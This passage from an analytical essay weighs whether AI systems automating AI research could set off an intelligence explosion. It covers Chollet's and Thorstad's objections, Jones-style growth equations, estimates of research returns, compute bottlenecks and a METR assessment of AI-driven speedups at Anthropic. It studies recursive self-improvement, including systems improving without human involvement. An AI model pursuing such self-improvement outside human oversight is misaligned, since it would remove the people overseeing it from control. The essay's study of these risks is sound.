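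Chollet's general law is therefore false, so his best argument that an intelligence explosion is impossible fails. His claim about science is still the essay's strongest evidence that it would be slower. If it takes exponentially more effort to keep discoveries coming at the same rate, each discovery takes more effort than the last, and this would be true for AI researchers too. More output also doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In a 2024 comment quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet warned that using language models to produce a hundred times as many low-quality papers would slow science down.

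### Has Chollet changed his mind?

Chollet's website now lists the essay as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", a weaker claim than impossibility and closer to Aaronson's verdict that the essay contained "some valuable critiques" but came nowhere near proving impossibility. The site also lists among his main research interests algorithms capable of autonomous abstraction, "i.e. general intelligence", which he had said did not exist. He began to define intelligence more carefully two years after the essay, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which called for a definition that allows AI systems to be compared with each other and with humans. The Decoder reported that in a 2025 talk he likened skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

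Chollet still thinks intelligence has a ceiling. In a 2026 post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge it can apply to new situations. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because at some point the ball is already nearly perfect. Towell takes him to mean that humans are close to that point. Machines may have faster processing and better memory, but Chollet thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

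Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables but can't help anyone think about all of them at once. His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among thousands of components. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold learned from many known proteins, so it isn't especially efficient with experience. But that answer would expose a problem with using his definition against Good, whose argument depends on machines being better at designing machines, however they manage it. A machine that learned no more efficiently than a person, but thought a thousand times faster and could copy itself, might still be a far better designer.

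Chollet's current work fits poorly with his claim that scientific progress stays linear. He co-founded Ndea, which Y Combinator's *Ndea* describes as building "a factory for rapid scientific advancement". Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of a March 2026 interview, reports that he expects artificial general intelligence by about 2030, possibly from a program of fewer than 10,000 lines working with a large body of knowledge. Ndea also wants its systems to keep improving without human involvement. In 2017 he wrote that humanity would develop superhuman AI collectively over centuries. Human-level AI by 2030 would not strictly contradict that, and he does not say in any of these later statements that he now expects an intelligence explosion. He still thinks intelligence has a ceiling, but he now seems to expect much faster progress toward it.

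## Do bottlenecks and diminishing returns stop the feedback?

Chollet's best evidence was that science takes more and more effort to advance at the same pace. Thorstad builds a more careful case on a similar observation. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish caught live in shallow water and take any bait, while the remaining ones are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer.

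Thorstad gives examples from several industries. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Chipmakers kept up with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but only by spending far more on research. Thorstad cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that sustaining this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

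Thorstad grants that AI researchers could master a large body of knowledge more easily than people can, but argues that the easy discoveries run out no matter who looks for them.

A single slow step can also limit how fast a whole process can go. Suppose a research project takes ten months, and AI can speed up 90 percent of the work without limit. The other 10 percent still takes a month, so the project can go at most ten times faster. Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. He expects some slow steps to be physical, such as mining materials and building factories. But a tenfold speedup would still be enormous, and the limit rises to a hundredfold if AI can speed up 99 percent of the work.

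Thorstad also thinks Chalmers picked a misleading example when he defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Many of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer, so the example illustrates design skill more than intelligence.

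Bottlenecks and diminishing returns are strong reasons to reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but they don't show how likely one is. As ideas get harder to find, the feedback slows only if research effort grows too slowly to compensate.

### The growth equation

Economists usually describe this race with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones (1995):

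d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

*A* is the level of AI technology, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *R* is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as much effort makes progress only twice as fast. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort keeps producing the same percentage growth. With a larger β, each further percent takes more effort.

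Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate of *R*^λ / *A*^β. If research effort stays fixed, growth slows as *A* rises. But if AI systems do the research, *R* can rise too. If *R* doubles whenever *A* doubles, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises only if λ is greater than β.

If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling of *A* takes about 15 percent longer than the one before (a factor of 2^0.2). If λ − β is +0.2, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before.

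| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 20 years | Keeps slowing |
| 0 | The same | 10 years | Exponential |
| +0.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | Hyperbolic, infinite after 7.7 years |

Historical data can help to estimate this return curve, which is the kind Yudkowsky asked for in 2013. If technology grows at a steady rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. At one doubling every two years, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about four times. The ratio for chips is therefore about 5, far above 1. The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion, because progress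 would still have accelerated if research effort had grown in step with the number of transistors.

Doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the amount of research anyone can do. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but Thorstad doubts that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. The argument therefore depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when AI technology improves by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1, the table applies.

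### Does software improve fast enough?

An elasticity of 1 is easiest to defend for software. If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, doubling the software's efficiency would let a developer run twice as many of them on the same chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of human researchers had grown, and concluded that software was probably improving faster, which puts λ/β above 1. In their model, progress would then keep accelerating without any new chips.

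Others have estimated the same ratio from different fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their results beside his own:

| Evidence | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
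| Several fields (Eth and Davidson) | – | 1–4 |
| Recent AI systems (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates of the ratio are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that with ratios of 1.2 to 1.9, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back.

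One weakness of these ratios is that computing power was also growing rapidly while researchers made the software gains. Some of those gains may have come from the extra chips, which an explosion driven by software alone would not have.

### Can more thinking replace more chips?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If they can't learn much without large experiments, a vast automated staff with a fixed number of chips would spend most of its time waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. A firm that can easily substitute computing power for employees should therefore have used far more computing power per employee.

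Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power, which is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and if it is 0, they are strict complements, so more of one is useless without more of the other. Their simpler model gave an estimate of 2.58. But the largest AI models had also grown, so a realistic experiment might need more computing power than before. When they counted how many experiments a firm could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

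If that second model is right, extra research labor cannot sustain an explosion. An explosion would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find, and then even a fixed human staff could produce one.

The data are too limited to choose between the models. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. That figure came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate for the same company and year that experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the estimate of −0.10 if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over the years, the estimate could be badly wrong.

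Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck objection by arguing that better algorithms make experiments more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. This reply works if small experiments are informative enough. If every test has to be nearly as large as the newest model, better algorithms don't help, because the newest model improves just as much and the tests have to keep up with it. Developers can already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, though Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed.

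Time and data could also limit the feedback. A training run can take three months or more, although more efficient training would shorten it, and developers can keep improving a model after its main training. After 2028, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's pace. Models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and coding, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Chan and colleagues expect data to be a tighter limit in fields such as biology.

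### While people still do part of the work

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough, with people still doing much of the research. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing power. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time.)

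They start with algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of AI ability. They set λ/β at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raised research productivity by about 15 percent, that gain would roughly double research effort, just enough for the loop to sustain itself.

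Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by just under half. The estimate is based on Anthropic's Claude models, which gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold speedup, which is a compound gain of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the speedup, so 9 percent is probably too high as an average. They also think the gain per point is rising, so the average may understate what the newest models contribute.

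The threshold does not depend on the scale of the index. If the points were twice as large, each would add more to research effort, but doubling efficiency would raise the index by half as many points. The threshold therefore avoids the problem Chalmers raised, that an explosion on one scale of intelligence can look like steady progress on another.

The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws on the same model and concludes that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. With a threshold of 15 percent, each point would speed up research by only 1.5 to 3 percent, and the same 16 points would speed it up by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6. Heavily discounting what engineers report about their own speed can bring the 9 percent figure down to this range. Naam still expects very rapid progress and says he could be wrong.

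Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement, and an explosion needs both. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, as in Thorstad's example. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

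Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work still left to people, so the slow tenth in Thorstad's example would keep shrinking. He puts capability returns at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, where anything above 1 is fast enough. His estimate for efficiency returns is the 1.07 in the table above. AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than research staff, which has grown about 2.4-fold.

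He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, and in another 37 percent only capability improved fast enough. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and describe the past. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it doesn't include the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu looked for. The results depended heavily on efficiency. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

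### Narrow and broad capabilities

Measuring AI ability on one index again raises the objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues respond by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research. AI systems could therefore quickly get better at improving algorithms while progressing much more slowly at, say, running a company.

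The feedback can thus start from a narrow ability, as in the version of the argument that Chalmers gives without relying on general intelligence, but the outcome might fall well short of what Good described. Machines could far surpass people in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and remain unreliable elsewhere.

Narrow feedback may also end quickly. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It would continue only if AI also learned to improve the other part.

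There is some evidence of this unevenness. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and human researchers graded the results. The agents could set up the software for their experiments, but they ignored feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed. AI has done better on more limited tests of judgment. Cunningham and colleagues cite one in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

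### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it mostly reflects narrow capabilities.

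According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

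The assessment is evidence against Naam's claim six weeks earlier that there were no signs of acceleration. It also bears on the computing bottleneck, because if AI help caused most of the speedup, as METR tentatively concludes, then extra research labor is still useful without an equally large increase in experiments. This would mean either that labor and experiments are not strict complements, or that labor was scarcer and experiments are not yet the limit.

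Doubling the pace of progress is still not self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's computing power and staff kept growing throughout the year, and nobody has observed what would happen if that growth stopped. A one-time boost to research also wears off. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would jump, but researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner and growth would fall back toward its old rate.

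Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, therefore argues that AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easy ideas that researchers have already used up, she estimates that AI must already be speeding up labor about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

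Engineers earlier reported a fourfold speedup, and a rise to twelvefold would suggest that the loop is getting stronger. The rise would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 percent per point if the models had gained fewer than about eight points between the two reports, or fewer than four if labor makes up only half of research effort. But both speedups are self-reports, and if engineers overestimate more as they delegate more of their work, the real rise could be much smaller.
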